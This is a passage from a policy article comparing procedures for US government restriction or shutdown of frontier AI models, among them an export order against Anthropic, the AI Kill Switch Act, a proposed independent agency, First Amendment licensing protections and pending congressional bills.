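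Critics also expect industry or politicians to capture any such agency and bend it to their own interests. Rasser answers that the present system is already captured, because outcomes depend on "which chief executive has which secretary's cell phone number". He calls Amazon a competitor of Anthropic, but Amazon is also a major investor in Anthropic, which makes its motives harder to read. His safeguards include fixed and staggered terms for the agency's leaders, published findings, competing outside evaluators, and funding from Congress instead of industry fees. These would make interference harder, but a president who chose all the leaders could still have a lot of influence.

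### The twelve questions as a test

The letter that four House members sent to Lutnick in June, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, can serve as a test for all these procedures. Most of its twelve questions ask who decided and on what evidence, when officials first contacted Anthropic, whether it could fix the fault, and how the restriction would end. The answers differ a good deal:

| | Who decides | On what evidence | Within what time | Chance to fix the fault first | How a restriction ends |
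|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | The developer | Its own tests and classified government tests | Up to 30 days | Yes, if the developer wants to | There is none to end |
| Export order | Commerce Department | An unpublished assessment | Immediately | Not guaranteed | When the department chooses |
| Amodei's framework | A government body | Published tests and an independent review | Not set in Anthropic's summary | Not set in the summary | Not set in the summary |
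| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland security secretary | A finding that an incident has occurred | Immediately; five days for an appeal | Not guaranteed | When the secretary or a court lifts it |
| Rasser's agency | An independent agency | Written findings that outsiders have checked | 72 hours, then 30 days | Yes, for narrow flaws | By decision, or automatically if a deadline passes |

The conflict between speed and due process is mostly about what happens while officials investigate. Shutting a model down first makes sense if:

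chance that the report is right × harm if the model stays up > cost of the shutdown

Milder remedies let a government act sooner and on weaker evidence. Suppose a three-day shutdown would cost users $100 million and the report has a 5 percent chance of being right. The harm would have to exceed $2 billion to justify the shutdown. If officials could prevent the same harm by blocking only security work, at a tenth of the cost, the threshold would fall to $200 million. Amodei's framework and Michael's export orders could both use milder remedies, though the June order didn't.

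The procedure also has to specify what happens when an agency runs out of time. Under the Kill Switch Act, a restriction stays in place if an official ignores the company's appeal, whereas under Rasser's plan it lapses if the agency misses its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds a similar weakness in a proposal for mandatory CAISI evaluations, which would let developers release a model if CAISI didn't finish in time. Missed deadlines are likely because CAISI has only about 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024, according to Rasser. He cites an estimate that it needs about $84 million a year.

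Some evidence has to stay secret because a detailed account of a working jailbreak would help attackers, but the developer needs that account to fix the fault. The account would have given Anthropic little new ability to attack anyone, so there is little reason to withhold it from the company unless it would expose an intelligence source. Officials could publish a shorter finding for everyone else. Rasser would require unclassified findings. The Kill Switch Act would require a report to Congress but exempt companies' confidential submissions from public disclosure.

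The House members also asked whether other models had the same capability and whether other developers would receive similar letters. If the capability is the danger, restricting only Anthropic achieves little while its competitors sell the same capability. Officials can justify singling out one company if its model is more capable, its safeguards are weaker, or its system has caused an incident. They should then have to run the same test on comparable models and show the difference. This would also protect against favouritism with fairly little effort, because the administration's friends and critics would have to pass the same test.

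### Licensing with First Amendment protections

A government that can block models before release is in effect licensing them, and courts distrust licences for speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, accepts that it is unclear whether model weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections so that the government doesn't first have to prove that they aren't.

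It would be sensible for Congress to address the First Amendment in any licensing law, because legal opinion is divided. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think that the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights, but they class limits on open release or API access as a prior restraint. An article in Lawfare argues that language models are "pure speech", so restrictions on them should face strict scrutiny, the most demanding test that courts apply. If Congress ignored the issue and a court agreed with the Lawfare article, the court could strike down the whole licensing system.

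The usual protections come from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship. A licensing body may delay publication only for a short, fixed period, and must then either grant the licence or go to court itself. There it must prove its case, and the judge must decide quickly. The Ninth Circuit panel in *Bernstein* applied these rules to encryption licences.

One possible system would give an agency 14 days to approve an American company's release of a model's weights or ask a judge to stop it. The agency could show the judge a dangerous exploit in private. The company could not publish the weights until the judge ruled.

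None of the other procedures fully meets this standard. The June order had no time limit, and Anthropic would have had to sue under a law that excludes most ordinary court review. The Kill Switch Act allows an appeal, but the company has to bring it, and the shutdown continues during the appeal. Rasser's proposal comes closest because it puts the burden of proof on the government and its orders lapse, but the agency wouldn't need to go to court first.

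These protections slow the government down, and judges may struggle to assess a cyber capability in two weeks. If a judge wrongly allows the release of a hosted model, the developer can still withdraw it, but published weights can't be recalled. Yet a developer's claim that it is exercising free speech is probably strongest when it publishes weights.

### Where the bills and orders stand

Trump's June 2 executive order remains in force. The restrictions from the June 12 letter are no longer in effect, but no court has ruled against the letter, so the Commerce Department could send a similar one to any developer.

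At the end of November, the Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, when all unfinished bills expire. House Democrats have elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest post, so he will be well placed to reintroduce it if it expires.

The FRONTIER Act, a wider bill from California Republican Jay Obernolte and Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, would require independent audits and incident reports and create an emergency authority, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The main dispute is over state laws. The bill as introduced would stop states from adding requirements in areas such as audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan published an outline that would let stricter state laws stand, but no new bill text had followed by the end of the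 month. Lieu and Anthropic oppose a weak federal law that overrides stronger state ones.

Amodei's November principles, Rasser's agency and Vagle's licensing system are still proposals in essays. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, and their leaders have backed calls for AI legislation, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Trump has dismissed such calls and could veto a bill. Overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in each house.
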